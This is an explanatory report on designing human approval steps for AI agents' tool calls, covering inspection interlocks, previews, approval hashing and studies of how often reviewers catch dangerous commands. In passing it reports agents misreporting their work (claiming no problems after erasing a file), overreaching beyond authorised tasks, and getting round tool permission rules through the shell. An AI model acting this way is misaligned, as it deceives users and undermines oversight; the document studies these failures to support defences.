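# Requiring Reviewers to Inspect the Exact Action Before Approving What an AI Proposes

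## What is a deliberate friction step, and why propose one?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for someone to read, an agent can send an email, edit a file or move money. Each instruction it gives a tool is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The arguments are the specific values the tool will act on, such as a recipient, an amount, a file path or the text of a command. Many agents stop before some of these calls and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or deny the action. Deliberate friction means adding a step before that approval counts. The person might have to open the exact command, view the data as it is now and as it would be after the action, or retype a key detail.

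Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found runtime approval in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026. They report that a single request to a coding agent, such as "refactor the authentication module", can set off dozens of approval prompts. Some developers now no longer ask a person to approve ordinary actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the company's coding agent would, by default, leave these decisions to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a human approver. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. Deliberate friction, such as making the reviewer retype something before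 approving, is a proposal for cases like those, not for routine actions like listing the files in a folder.

An action is high-stakes when the possible loss is large, when the action is hard to undo, or when it affects people other than the one approving it. These properties often occur together, but not always. Deleting a huge folder does little harm if a good backup exists, and a forty-dollar payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover but hardly matter. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a similar scale. A score of 0 meant a fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file; 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database; and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code.

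In an invented example, a company's finance agent asks a reviewer to approve "pay invoice 4471 to Harlow Supplies". The reviewer knows Harlow Supplies and has been expecting the bill. But the arguments of the tool call show 48,200 dollars going to a bank account that someone changed that morning. The change may be innocent, since suppliers do switch banks, but a payment fraud would look the same. The sensible response is to deny the payment and call Harlow on a number already on file.

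The words in that prompt are the agent's description of what it is about to do. The money moves according to the exact action, meaning the tool call as the software will execute it. A prompt can easily leave out the exact action, and capturing and displaying it reliably is a separate engineering problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on approval screens in which the "conventional" prompt carried only a short description of the action, while other groups of participants received the exact arguments.

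Even the exact action doesn't always show that something is wrong. Hossain and colleagues call a violation local when it is evident from the proposed call and its arguments, as with Harlow's new account, and cumulative when a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the call to earlier steps. In their example of a cumulative violation, a user tells an agent to send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look correct, so a reviewer could read the arguments in full and find no reason to object.

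### The kinds of step

A designer has several things to choose from when putting something between the prompt and the approval. For invoice 4471 they would come out roughly like this:

| Kind of step | What the reviewer must do before the payment can go ahead |
|---|---|
| Revealing information | Open the arguments, with the amount and the changed account |
| Delay | Wait ten seconds |
| Retyping a detail | Type the amount, or the last four digits of the account |
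| Deciding first | Enter the expected payee, account and amount before seeing the agent's version |
| Stating a reason | Write a line on why the payment is proper |
| Second approver | Get a colleague to approve it as well |

An inspection step, such as opening the arguments, requires the reviewer to open or view the exact action or its effects before the approve button works. For a deletion, the reviewer might have to open a before-and-after view, which shows the affected data as it is now and as it would be after the deletion.

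Waiting, retyping, deciding first and giving a reason all force the reviewer to make an effort, which may or may not lead them to check the new bank account. A ten-second wait adds no information to the screen. Retyping the last four digits of the account number makes the reviewer look at the right field, but a reviewer who copies them from the prompt will accurately copy a fraudster's digits. Typing them from last month's payment record would expose the mismatch with the new account. A second approver is a different kind of remedy because it adds a person rather than a task, and that person may see the same uninformative prompt.

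In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) group several such devices under the name "strategic friction". In one, users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. In another, users see a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at a high-stakes moment. A third, "action gating", requires explicit verification before the agent proceeds down a consequential path, and is the most similar to an inspection step. They also favour a second human review for consequential actions, but treat it as part of deciding which actions need sign-off.

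Getting people to spend extra effort on the content is harder than adding the effort. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six kinds of friction into a chatbot and tried them on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One version hid the chatbot's answer unless the user held down four keys at once; another made users draft their own answer first. All six raised workload and time on task. The effort supported people's involvement when it kept them working on the response itself, but hindered them when they spent it on satisfying the constraint or managing the interface. The participants had no harmful action to catch, so the study offers no evidence about mistaken approvals. It does give a reason to ask what the reviewer will be looking at while performing any proposed step.

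A plain "Are you sure?" fails that test because it adds a click but no information. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Donald Norman says the question comes at the wrong time. People have just requested an operation, so they are usually certain they want it, and they are thinking about the action rather than the object it will affect. They may be sure they want to delete a file without noticing which file they selected. He suggests displaying the action and the object together, prominently. He also distinguishes slips from mistakes. Someone who hits the wrong key is surprised by the confirmation and cancels, but someone who means to close a window and has the wrong one in mind expects the confirmation and doesn't read it. Approving an agent's action looks more like the second case. The reviewer expected a bill from Harlow and has received one, so they honestly answer yes to "Are you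 sure you want to pay Harlow Supplies?"

### Where the idea comes from

The inspection step has a precedent in engineering design that Norman calls a forcing function, a constraint that blocks the next stage of an operation until the person completes the current one correctly. He describes three forms. An interlock enforces the proper order of operations, as when a car with an automatic transmission will not leave Park until the driver presses the brake. A lock-in keeps an operation from ending too early, as when a program warns about unsaved work before closing. A lockout keeps people away from danger, as when a gate on a public staircase stops people fleeing a fire from running past the ground floor into the basement.

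An approve button that stays disabled until the reviewer has opened the action's arguments is an interlock, like the one that keeps a car in Park until the driver presses the brake. Pressing the brake makes it safe to shift, but a reviewer can open the arguments without reading them.

Medicine borrowed the word "forcing" for mental strategies. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry of Dalhousie University proposed that emergency doctors learn to monitor their own thinking and use deliberate strategies to prevent diagnostic errors. Some of these strategies are universal, some generic, and some specific to a known pitfall. Teachers can train doctors to use them, but no machine enforces them. Croskerry (2013) still treated forcing functions as an important concept in a review of ways to counter bias. In work on AI, "cognitive forcing" has come to mean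 a design that interrupts quick acceptance so that the person reasons about the case, which returns enforcement to the interface.

Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016) took the term "friction" from popular articles on user experience, where it meant a point of difficulty that designers should remove. In *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, they argued that small difficulties can be beneficial when added on purpose. They called such an obstacle a microboundary. It creates a brief pause before an action, meant to move a person from fast, automatic thinking to slower, deliberate thinking. They compared it to freezing a credit card in a block of ice, so that the owner can still use it but has time to think first.

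In one set of experiments that Cox and colleagues cite, people copied numbers more accurately from a less legible font, with no measurable difference in how long the task took. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a reviewer to look hard at an account number, but the participants only had to copy the digits correctly, while a reviewer has to judge whether they are the right digits. Cox and colleagues also left to future work how frequent exposure affects a microboundary. Five years later, Gould, Chuang and colleagues (2021), who organised the conference session described in *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction*, were still asking which settings suit friction best.

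### Counting errors

A reviewer can go wrong in two ways. An unsafe approval is approving an action that the reviewer should have denied. A wrong denial is denying an action that the reviewer should have approved. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer denies:

catch rate = harmful actions denied ÷ all harmful actions

The share of harmful actions that get through, the unsafe approval rate, is one minus this figure. Neither number means much without a count of wrong denials. Suppose, with invented figures, that the finance agent makes 100 requests in a week and 2 of them are harmful. A reviewer who denies everything has a perfect catch rate but makes 98 wrong denials. No supplier gets paid, and the agent is useless to the company. Because an interface can score well on safety by making people reject everything, Hossain and colleagues report approvals of legitimate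 requests alongside unsafe approvals.

Overall accuracy misleads in the opposite direction. With the same 100 requests, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98 times but misses both harmful payments. A reviewer who catches one of them and wrongly stops five good payments is right only 94 times, yet most finance directors would prefer this second reviewer. Accuracy also depends on the mix of requests. Each participant in the study by Hossain and colleagues judged six harmful requests and six legitimate ones. An accounts department should expect a far smaller proportion of harmful requests, so an accuracy score from that study cannot simply carry over to an ordinary working week.

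Two tendencies push reviewers towards unsafe approvals. Habituation is the decline in attention to a message that a person sees repeatedly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its effect on people who supervise agents as approval fatigue, in which after enough clicking they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Either can occur without the other. A new employee on her first morning has seen no prompts, but may still approve the Harlow payment because she assumes the agent has matched the invoice. A colleague who distrusts the agent may click past the four-hundredth prompt of the month without reading it. Changing the look of the prompt might get the colleague to read it, but would not make the new employee check the agent's work.

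### The case for and the case against

An inspection step is useful because the reviewer often needs to see very little to decide correctly. For invoice 4471, the changed account is enough, but even a reviewer with good judgment can miss it if the prompt doesn't show it. The step shows them the change while they can still stop the payment, and does so every time, whether or not they are suspicious. This need not take much time, since ten payments a day at fifteen seconds each take two and a half minutes. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who only supervise automation gradually lose the skills and awareness that supervision requires, so a system that depends on their judgment has to keep them exercising it.

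The argument against a friction step is that people learn to perform it without reading, or get rid of it. Norman describes operators who defeated the dead man's switch, which stops a machine when its operator lets go, by tying down the control or putting a heavy weight on the pedal. He also admits to closing programs without saving because he knows that the message about unsaved work will save it for him. While building their prototypes, Chen and Gero noticed that users could easily get round a minimum prompt length, and had to add a check for repeated sentences. A reviewer can open and close a panel of arguments in half a second. Norman also warns that many people will deliberately disable a step if it is enough of a nuisance. In Claude Code, where users approve 97% of permission prompts, Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed, even though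 these prompts involved no extra step. A company whose reviewers had learned to click through the inspection would still send the 48,200 dollars, and its records would show that someone had inspected the account.

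## How can a system show exactly what will be executed?

An inspection step only helps if the reviewer sees the payment the bank will actually receive. The agent is a poor source for this because it may misreport its own work. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, mostly from GitHub issues. In one, the agent claimed "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The software around the agent therefore has to capture each call, work out what the call would do, and hold it until a person decides.

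### Capturing the call

The model doesn't run its own tool calls. A surrounding program, often called a harness, runs them, and it can pause first to copy the tool's name and arguments straight from the call. For invoice 4471 the copy might look like this:

```
send_payment
  invoice:   4471
  payee:     Harlow Supplies
  amount:    48,200.00 USD
  account:   ending 7730
```

The system doesn't use the agent's own sentence, "pay invoice 4471 to Harlow Supplies", to show what will be executed. The approval screen designed by Hossain and colleagues also avoids relying on the agent's description, and takes the tool, the file and the recipient from a trusted recorder. They assume an attacker who can plant text in an email or document that the agent reads, but who can't alter the recorder. If the attacker tricked the agent into calling the payment routine with a different account, the screen would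 still show that account.

The capture point has to cover every route the agent could use to move the money. Coding agents usually have built-in tools for reading and editing files, and a shell, which runs any command they give it. Zhong and colleagues identified 77 reports in which rules on the built-in tools did not apply to the shell. An agent blocked from reading a file with the built-in tool could still print it with the shell command `cat`. A finance department would have the same problem if its agent had to ask before calling `send_payment` but could also log in to the bank's website. The simplest remedy is to give the bank credentials to the program that handles approvals, not to the agent.

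Even the real arguments of a tool call can be unreadable. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools. *Tools* (2026), the part of its specification that covers tool calls, gives the example of a shopping basket that later calls refer to only as `bsk_a1b2c3`. It recommends that developers use opaque identifiers like this because a visible structure invites guessing. But a prompt to pay for `bsk_a1b2c3` would give the exact argument without showing the buyer what was in the basket, so the display has to look up the contents. A payment tool that took only a supplier number would be worse, since the bank account wouldn't appear in the call at all.

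Under the specification, a client, meaning the application that connects the model to its tools, "SHOULD" show tool inputs to the user before making the call, to avoid malicious or accidental data leaks. Clients should also ask users to confirm sensitive operations and log tool use. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. The specification does require clients to treat annotations, the optional notes that describe how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so an untrusted note describing a tool as harmless is no reason to skip the confirmation prompt.

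The protocol does not require a particular user interface, and the guidance covers a call's inputs but not its effects. This version dates from July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next one for 30 March 2027.

A tool can also ask the user a question in the middle of a call. In a sample that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the release candidate, the message is "Delete 3 files?" and the answer is true or false. The file names are in a separate encoded field, which decodes to a list of "a", "b" and "c". The sample only illustrates a message format, but a developer who copied it would be asking people to approve a deletion with a message that gives the number of files and not their names.

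### Working out the effect

Once it has the call, the system reads the records that the call would touch. For invoice 4471 these are the company's bank balance, the status of the invoice, and Harlow's supplier record with its past payments. The system then works out how the records would look afterwards. Some tools offer a dry run, in which they go through the operation and report what they would do without doing it. Where a tool has no dry run, the system can try the action on a copy of the data, or simply calculate the result. Arithmetic is enough for a payment:

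| | Now | After the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Company's bank balance | $310,500 | $262,300 |
| Invoice 4471 | Unpaid | Paid |
| Total paid to Harlow this year | $96,400 | $144,600 |

This before-and-after view is accurate, but it would look the same if a thief owned the new account. The payment history would reveal the fraud, because the last 11 payments to Harlow went to an account ending 2216. For a deletion, the "after" column is more useful, because anyone would hesitate to approve shrinking a customer table from 18,412 rows to 212. A designer has to choose the comparison that would reveal a mistake for each kind of action.

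A small open-source project called mcp4h generates such a comparison for file edits. Its developer points out that a model's request to replace one line with another is based on a whole conversation, while the user sees only the two lines and may need the text around them. The project's editing tool therefore always produces a diff, a display of the lines removed and added. It shows the diff only to the user, not to the model.

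Reviewers may also want to know whether they can undo the action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Practitioners understood an agent mainly through what they could observe and review, such as its outputs, changes and logs, and were less sure what it did behind the scenes. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends, among other things, that permission systems make reversibility clearer. On the Harlow screen, one line would be enough: "Can be undone only if the receiving bank returns the money." The recommendation rests on what practitioners reported about their work, so it is still unclear whether such a line would change anyone's decision.

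### Holding the approve button

The reviewer's screen for invoice 4471 might now read:

```
Pay Harlow Supplies, invoice 4471

Amount         $48,200.00                          [open]
Bank account   ending 7730, CHANGED TODAY          [open]
Undo           only if the receiving bank returns the money

[Deny]     [Approve: open both items first]
```

Deny works from the start, because nobody should have to complete an inspection in order to refuse. Approve stays inactive until the reviewer has opened the amount and the bank account. Opening the amount shows the invoice beside the purchase order. Opening the bank account shows:

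```
This payment         ending 7730
Last 11 payments     ending 2216
Changed              today 09:14, through the supplier portal
Confirmed by phone   no record
```

The reviewer now has good reason to ring Harlow. Even a reviewer in a hurry will see the change, because the warning is in the summary line. The interlock adds the history, which would clutter the first screen. Only fields that could reverse the decision should have an interlock. If the reviewer also had to open the invoice date, the currency and the payment reference, they might click through the bank account without reading it.

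### Tying the approval to the payment

The software may execute a different action from the one the reviewer approved, so an approval has to apply only to the displayed arguments. A system can enforce this with a hash, a short code calculated from the full text of the call. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different hash. The system stores the hash with the approval, recalculates it just before sending the payment, and blocks the payment if the two hashes differ. The approval should also expire after a short time and work only once, or the agent could use it to pay Harlow twice.

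Hossain and colleagues include this tie among their design principles, along with a new check if the arguments change after review. Wang and colleagues note that LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets reviewers edit an action's arguments as well as approve or reject it. Correcting the account number creates a new call, so the system has to prepare a new preview and a new hash for it.

A call with the approved arguments can still be wrong if the records have changed since the reviewer saw them. Suppose the reviewer confirms the new account with Harlow and approves the payment, which the system queues for the afternoon. A colleague who doesn't know this pays invoice 4471 by hand at lunchtime. The queued call still matches its hash and would pay the invoice a second time. To prevent this, the system must also store the version of each record it displayed, here the unpaid invoice and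 the supplier's bank details, and compare it with the current record at execution. Ideally the check and the payment are one indivisible operation, so that no record can change between them.

Files need similar treatment because the contents of `report.csv` can change while its name stays the same. Model Context Protocol maintainers have drafted an extension for file transfers in which the application gets the user's approval before sending a file. The file's details can include a digest (a hash of the contents), and a tool may require one. An approval that covered the digest would cover the file's contents as well as its name.

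The last step is to log the decision, with the exact arguments, the values on the screen, the fields the reviewer opened, and the result. The entry should record "opened bank account details, 4 seconds" rather than "bank account verified", because the software can detect only the first. Denials also need detail. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach. "Denied: don't use this account until Harlow confirms it" lets the agent prepare the payment again later. A bare "denied" might lead it to look for another way to pay the same account.

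### Dynamic linking in European payments

European Union law ties the approval of many electronic payments to the amount and the payee. The rule, known as dynamic linking, is in Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 and has applied since September 2019. When a customer pays online, the bank or other payment provider must make the customer aware of both details. The customer's approval generates an authentication code that must be specific to that amount and payee. Changing either one makes the code invalid, so malware that swaps in another payee after the customer approves cannot use the code.

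This is the same idea as storing a hash with the approval, except that the payment provider enforces it. The requirement may not cover a company's finance agent, though, because the regulation allows an exemption for dedicated corporate payment processes if the authorities are satisfied that these are equally secure. A business therefore can't assume that its bank will make this check.

Dynamic linking would not catch the Harlow fraud either, because the payer agrees to the wrong account from the beginning. The code would be valid for 48,200 dollars to the account ending 7730. Another European rule, the Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, comes closer to addressing that problem. Since October 2025, it has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account number before the customer authorises a transfer. It would be useful to show a mismatch on the reviewer's screen,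 but a match would not prove that the account is the right one, because a fraudster can open an account under a similar name.

### Forms already in use

Software developers had previews of this kind long before they had agents. The common ones differ in how much of the procedure they cover.

| Form | What the reviewer sees | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| File diff | Lines removed and added | What the program will do when someone runs it |
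| Terraform saved plan | Cloud resources to create, change or destroy | Values that exist only after the change, and manual changes since the plan |
| Database preview | Number of rows affected, sometimes with a sample | Which rows, if it gives only a count |
| Expandable tool call | A short summary, with the arguments on demand | The effects of the call |

Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing cloud servers and networks, comes closest to the whole sequence. Its plan command compares the current infrastructure with the configuration the user wants and lists every resource Terraform would create, change or destroy. The user can save this plan to a file and apply it later. Terraform then carries out only those steps and doesn't ask for confirmation, so the reviewer has to inspect the plan beforehand. If Terraform's record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made, Terraform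 rejects the plan as stale.

Terraform compares the plan with its own record, so that check can miss a change somebody made by hand in the cloud provider's console. The plan also shows some values, such as the address of a server that doesn't exist yet, only as "known after apply".

A reviewer can run a database deletion inside a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect only on a final command. The database reports how many rows the deletion affected, and the reviewer then commits the change or rolls it back. If the agent's task was to remove 40 test accounts and the count is 18,200, the deletion's condition is wrong. However, an open transaction can lock those rows against other users while the reviewer decides. Counting the matching rows first and running the deletion later avoids the locks, but it brings back the gap between review and execution, during which the set of matching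 rows can change.

Agents vary widely in what they show users before asking for approval. Wang and colleagues classified these displays from public documentation and found that ChatGPT's Actions feature and the default mode of the Manus agent show little more than "Allow this action?". Claude Code by default prints the raw command, which programmers can judge but most other people can't. Google's Gemini CLI explains the risk when it asks for wider permissions. GitHub Copilot's agent mode and Cursor's admin controls first show a summary that the user can expand. Claude Code shows a diff for file edits, as does the coding agent Devin when it submits its work for review.

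Prompts show the most detail for file edits and whole plans, but the prompt people see most often is a single command on one line. The classification records what a prompt displays and which answers it accepts. It has no category for prompts that make the reviewer open the details before answering, so it doesn't show how many agents have an inspection step.

### Where the display fails

A reviewer can see the exact command in a prompt and still not know what it will do. Zhong and colleagues coded "uninformative approval", where the prompt showed a command without its effects on files, as a cause in 31 of 290 public reports, or about 11 percent. Such a collection can't be used to estimate how often ordinary prompts are uninformative. The team labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and then manually reviewed the agent's labels.

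In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in one file. The approval prompt displayed shell code that tested whether the file existed, made the replacement, and searched for the result. A diff would have shown the one-word change in two lines.

Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A reviewer who sees `python3 setup.py` knows that a script will run but can't see what the script contains. Requiring the reviewer to open the script would help if it were short and complete, but scripts can also call other scripts or install packages that contain their own code. Zhong and colleagues describe a project with a malicious dependency, which is outside code that the project relies on. When an agent builds the project with the ordinary command `cargo build`, the dependency reads the user's private login key and changes the shell's settings, and the command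 shows neither action.

In one report, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory, because the shell expands an unescaped tilde to that directory's path. A reviewer could have read the whole command and approved it, but a list of the files it would delete would have been much harder to approve.

For file changes, the most thorough method is to let the command run but hold back its effects. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS in which the agent works normally, but its changes go to a separate staging area. The user reviews a list of files that the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, then commits or discards the changes. The agent can't commit them itself. In their example, a malicious script adds an entry to the file that controls who can log in to the machine and deletes an audit log, and the user sees both changes during the review.

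The team tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in the staging area, where a user who recognised them as wrong could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate was 99%, the same as without YoloFS, and users had fewer prompts to answer.

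Staging doesn't work for everything. An agent can't unread a password, so YoloFS requires permission before the agent opens a sensitive file. Effects on other people's systems are even harder to stage. A company can simulate its own ledger, but not what the recipient of an email will do, or what Harlow's supposed bank will do with 48,200 dollars after receiving it. Some payment services offer a test mode, but it uses invented accounts, so the reviewer can't learn anything about a real one from it.

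An accurate display of one call also can't reveal a violation that lies in earlier steps, like the invoice rows inside the auditor's file. Hossain and colleagues deal with this by tracking where files come from. Whenever the agent writes a file, the recorder assigns it the ancestry of every file that went into it:

ancestry of new file ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ ancestry of input 2 ∪ …

The new file's ancestry includes at least everything in its inputs' ancestry. The rule is deliberately cautious, since it keeps an input on the list even if none of its text survived. When the agent asks to send `report.csv`, the screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with a notice that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and a link to the recorded steps behind that notice. The experiment on approval interfaces addresses whether reviewers make better decisions with such a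 screen.

The ancestry is only as reliable as the record, and Hossain and colleagues plan for gaps in it. Their monitor classifies an action as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown when the evidence is incomplete. In the cautious setting they tested, the gate blocks both violations and unknown actions. The screen is meant to show when evidence is missing. For invoice 4471, it would include the line "Owner of account ending 7730: unknown", which most payment forms would omit.

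## How often do reviewers catch a harmful action at an ordinary prompt?

Two studies from August 2026 found very different rates at which reviewers catch harmful actions without an added inspection step. When Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into people's sessions with a coding agent, 13.6% of the people refused it. In a simulation of everyday errands, people refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task.

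### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code in it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

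Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) denied the command. With a sample that large, chance would move the figure by only about two percentage points either way, so any serious doubt about it has to be about how the test was set up.

Anthropic's automated reviewer judged the same commands and blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Since both judged the same set, it is possible to compare them command by command. The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the automated reviewer allowed. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

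| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated reviewer caught almost everything the testers caught. If a denial from either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have blocked 943 commands, just 6 more than the automated reviewer did alone. The testers denied 15% of the commands it blocked and 5% of those it allowed. So they were least useful on the commands it allowed, where a second opinion could have made a difference, perhaps because those commands looked less alarming to both.

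Testers also denied fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. People may have stopped reading, but the drop could also come from differences between the testers in each group. Each tester saw only one planted command, and Anthropic doesn't explain what determined when it appeared. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, the late group would have contained more of them, and the catch rate would have dropped even if nobody became less attentive. Laboratory studies of habituation avoid this problem by following the same person through many repetitions.

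About five in six testers approved a dangerous command before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue from a long session can't explain most of the misses. If a friction step only kept reviewers as alert as they were at the start, they would still approve most of these commands.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have approved a command that wipes a disposable test environment because it does no real damage. They had also come to do coding work and may have thought that refusing a command would get in the way. An accounts clerk responsible for her employer's money has more reason to read what she is approving.

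The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The test included a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary work than the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which half the requests were harmful.

It's harder to tell how difficult the task was, because Anthropic calls the commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them, and a command that is clear to a security engineer may mean nothing to someone else. The article describes the participants as professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his software blog, calls them developers. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers denied, so we can't tell whether the 143 recognised the danger or simply denied prompts more often than other people.

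Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment in the article that announced the automated reviewer as the default. Willison accepted that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep a system safe, but noted that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He asked for independent confirmation of the article's separate claim about the agent's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. The human catch rate should be independently confirmed too.

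An automated reviewer may also handle clearly dangerous commands best. In March 2026 Anthropic tested an earlier version of the automated reviewer on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone further than an employee had authorised. The reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents.

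Some of those 52 actions were in the collection because an employee had denied them at the time. So people working on their own projects catch some bad requests, including ones a model may miss. The collection can't show what share they catch, because it leaves out the harmful actions that employees approved and nobody noticed later.

### A simulated day of errands

The figure of about 60% comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of people who don't work in software. One group of 34 participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases, and had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions. Eleven of these were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants denied 142 of the 238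 overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

Nothing was at stake in this study either. Participants received ten dollars for about 11 minutes, and the agent touched no real accounts. People in a simulated setting can still turn down a majority of bad requests, so low stakes can't fully explain Anthropic's result.

Several other differences could explain the gap. Participants only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding work. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the 18 prompts were for overreaching actions, which repeatedly reminded participants that the agent could go wrong. Participants had also answered questions beforehand about what they would let an assistant do. Finally, 18 prompts are too few to test what happens after 50.

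The catch rate depended heavily on the action:

| Action outside the agent's task | Participants who approved it, of 34 |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add 12 dollars of travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a 25-dollar lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

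The airport call was outside the assigned task, but many travellers would welcome it. When that action is excluded, participants caught 68% of the overreach, but about a third still let the agent permanently delete a file that nobody had asked it to delete.

Another 35 participants used the same prompts after writing standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask", which left the decision to them when the action came up. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about, or 67%, compared with 40% in the group that wrote no rules. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected. But the groups aren't directly comparable, because Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later without random assignment, and its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them.

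These results vary too much for a company to apply a published catch rate to its own reviewers, but it could measure its own rate using Anthropic's method. The software would occasionally show a finance reviewer a fake payment request with a changed bank account, record whether the reviewer approves it, and make sure no money moves either way. A few dozen of these tests over several months would give a rough baseline for that office.

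### What an approval rate leaves out

Usage data from real work avoids the artificial setting, but it measures how often users approve prompts rather than how often they catch harmful actions. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

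Reviewers may well catch harmful actions, but the approval rate can't establish that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewer approves 970. The catch rate is 100% if the 30 denials include all 10 harmful requests and zero if all 30 fell on legitimate ones, yet the approval rate is 97% in both cases. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so a higher approval rate could even mean better judgment.

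The approval rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate if the number of harmful requests is known:

catch rate ≤ all denials ÷ harmful requests

At the 97% approval rate Anthropic reports, reviewers would deny 30 of every 1,000 requests. If 100 of those 1,000 were harmful, the denials could catch at most 30% of the harmful ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the requests were harmful, so we can't calculate this maximum for its data.

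The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. People may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. The mix of people and commands may also have changed, because users who bypass the prompts or pre-approve certain commands drop out of the count. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people give it more autonomy as they gain experience.

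Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than preference, so a system that learns from them could automate a user's inattention.

### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a difference in scrutiny. If so, it would support adding friction, because it would mean that the same people do read when what they are shown is worth reading. However, the difference in rejection rates could have other explanations.

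For one thing, a plan contains many decisions and a prompt usually contains one. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each decision, independently of the others, then a plan with 16 decisions would fail

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of the time. The 16 is chosen to make the numbers match, and real objections aren't independent. But the calculation shows that a user could give every decision exactly the same attention and still reject plans 13 times as often.

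Rejecting a plan also disrupts little, since the agent hasn't done anything yet, while denying a command halfway through interrupts work the user wants finished. The reason for rejecting a plan may have nothing to do with safety; the user may just prefer a different database library. And if the user has already corrected the plan, the commands that follow should contain fewer surprises, so good plan review could partly explain a high approval rate for commands.

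Plans are also easier to read because they describe the work in ordinary sentences, while a permission prompt may show only a raw command. A low rejection rate might then come from people who read the prompt but couldn't find anything to object to.

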